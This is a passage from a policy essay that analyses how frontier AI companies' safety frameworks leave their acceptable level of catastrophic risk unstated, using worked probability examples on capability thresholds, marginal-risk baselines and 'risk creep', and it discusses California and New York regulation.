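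No company documented a process for setting a risk tolerance. Almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance and on justifying departures from industry norms. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard sequence in which an organisation decides how to judge whether a risk is acceptable before it identifies and analyses any risks. AI companies have published elaborate procedures for the later steps but have not completed this one.

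The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, so a company could have an unpublished risk tolerance. The criteria also come from a framework that draws on nuclear power and aviation, and someone who doubts that AI companies should copy those industries could question the low scores. But the policies state no probability, however they are scored.

Stelling and colleagues also point out that a stated tolerance makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Without a published figure for the risk xAI would tolerate, outsiders had only the change in wording to judge whether it was now accepting more risk.

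### How capability thresholds hide a tolerance

Companies usually apply two thresholds in turn. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is an ability that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology". If a model has that ability, the company applies the second, a deployment threshold, to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this arrangement stops companies from adding safeguards too early or too late. Companies can also test a model's abilities before anyone has been harmed.

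But a company can't choose either threshold without accepting some level of risk. Suppose it requires extra safeguards only when a model scores 80% on a biology test. A model just below that score adds 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and a capable group attempts an attack once every 50 years on average. The added yearly risk is:

1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 1,000

The company implicitly accepts a risk of at least 1 in 1,000 a year, although its policy contains only a test score. If attempts became ten times as frequent, the same policy would allow a risk of 1 in 100. Most companies would not detect that increase through their own procedures. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 companies scores of 10% or less for monitoring changes outside their models, such as attackers becoming more capable.

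The deployment threshold has the same problem. Suppose a stronger model adds 50 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and its safeguards stop 90% of attackers. With one attempt every 50 years, the remaining risk is:

1/50 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

If the safeguards stopped 99% of attackers, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk depends on how low the risk must be. No company specified a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

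A company can set a precise threshold without stating how much risk it accepts. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But OpenAI doesn't state how much more likely a catastrophe becomes at that speed, or what likelihood it would accept. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell why the threshold is a fifth rather than a half.

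### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Many companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. The answer depends on the baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum found that its members used different ones in mid-2025:

| Company | Baseline or rule for comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, when assessing risk before safeguards |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without comparable protection |
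| Google | May adjust security if widely available models are similar and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| Meta | What people can already do with existing tools, including other companies' most advanced models |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools |

The best argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a company's decision would change. If terrorists can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one protects nobody, and the company might give up a valuable product.

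The trouble is that every release can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000, and companies consider it acceptable for a new model to raise the current risk by a tenth:

| Models released | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 570 |

If six companies each released five such models in a year, the risk would rise 17-fold, yet each company could truthfully say that its latest model had added little. If they had to compare the total risk with the original 1 in 10,000, none could release a second model that raised it further. The Frontier Model Forum calls this danger "risk creep".

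Even with a fixed baseline, a company may relax its safeguards when a rival does. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed this if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". Under this approach, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone, which is the reverse of holding AI to the strictest existing regime.

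Anthropic and OpenAI each promised, as a condition, to remain more protective than the rival in question. OpenAI also had to announce the change publicly and confirm that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions would slow a decline in standards, but a company could meet the first by being only slightly more careful than a reckless competitor.

Google's rule also relies on weak evidence. Even if a widely available model has not demonstrably contributed to a severe risk, a similar model may not be safe, because a model that added a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year would probably not cause one for centuries.

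The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to compare their standards. This might stop standards from falling, but it would make the industry's present practice the test of what is acceptable, which is the kind of bootstrapping that Fischhoff criticised.

### Companies' reasons for not stating a number

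One reason is that the numbers would be unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers rely on qualitative judgements or experts' guesses because they have no record of past failures. Google DeepMind said it had no acceptance criteria for misalignment because its thresholds in this area were "exploratory".

A company can decide that it would refuse a 1 in 100,000 risk before it knows how to measure one. Poor estimates are therefore a weaker reason to avoid stating a limit than to avoid claiming that a model's risk is exactly 1 in 50,000. A company might reasonably worry that the public would mistake a published limit for proof that its models met it, but it could prevent this by also publishing how uncertain its risk estimates are.

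Competition is another reason. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others continued with weaker safeguards. This is a problem for a company acting alone, but it is also an argument for a law that binds all companies.

The industry group also argues that "inclusive public discourse" and suitable institutions, rather than companies alone, should determine which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable. This is a fair point about legitimacy, but companies make the trade-off every time they release a model. Their policies also show little sign of such public discussion, since almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about risk tolerance.

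The law may give companies a further reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. It would be harder to show in court that a developer had failed to keep risk "acceptable" than that it had broken a promise to keep risk below 1 in 100,000.

### Whether this practice answers the sceptic

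The sceptic argued that no existing limit can justify one for AI, because the differences between limits are largely accidents of statute and politics. Current AI laws and company policies escape that argument only because they set no figure for the acceptable probability, and so don't borrow an arbitrary one from another industry. Each company still has an implied tolerance, and nobody has explained why it should be at that level.

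The inconsistency the sceptic complained about is also appearing within AI policy. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths, and OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. These thresholds serve somewhat different purposes, but they cover similar models and much the same public, so consent and the cost of safety don't obviously explain the differences.

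Existing law could reveal some of the hidden choices. Developers in California must already explain how they set their thresholds, and developers in New York must do so from 1 January 2027. A new office within New York's financial regulator will also have power to make rules under the RAISE Act. If that power extends far enough, the office could ask each developer to estimate the yearly risk its thresholds allow and to justify accepting that risk.
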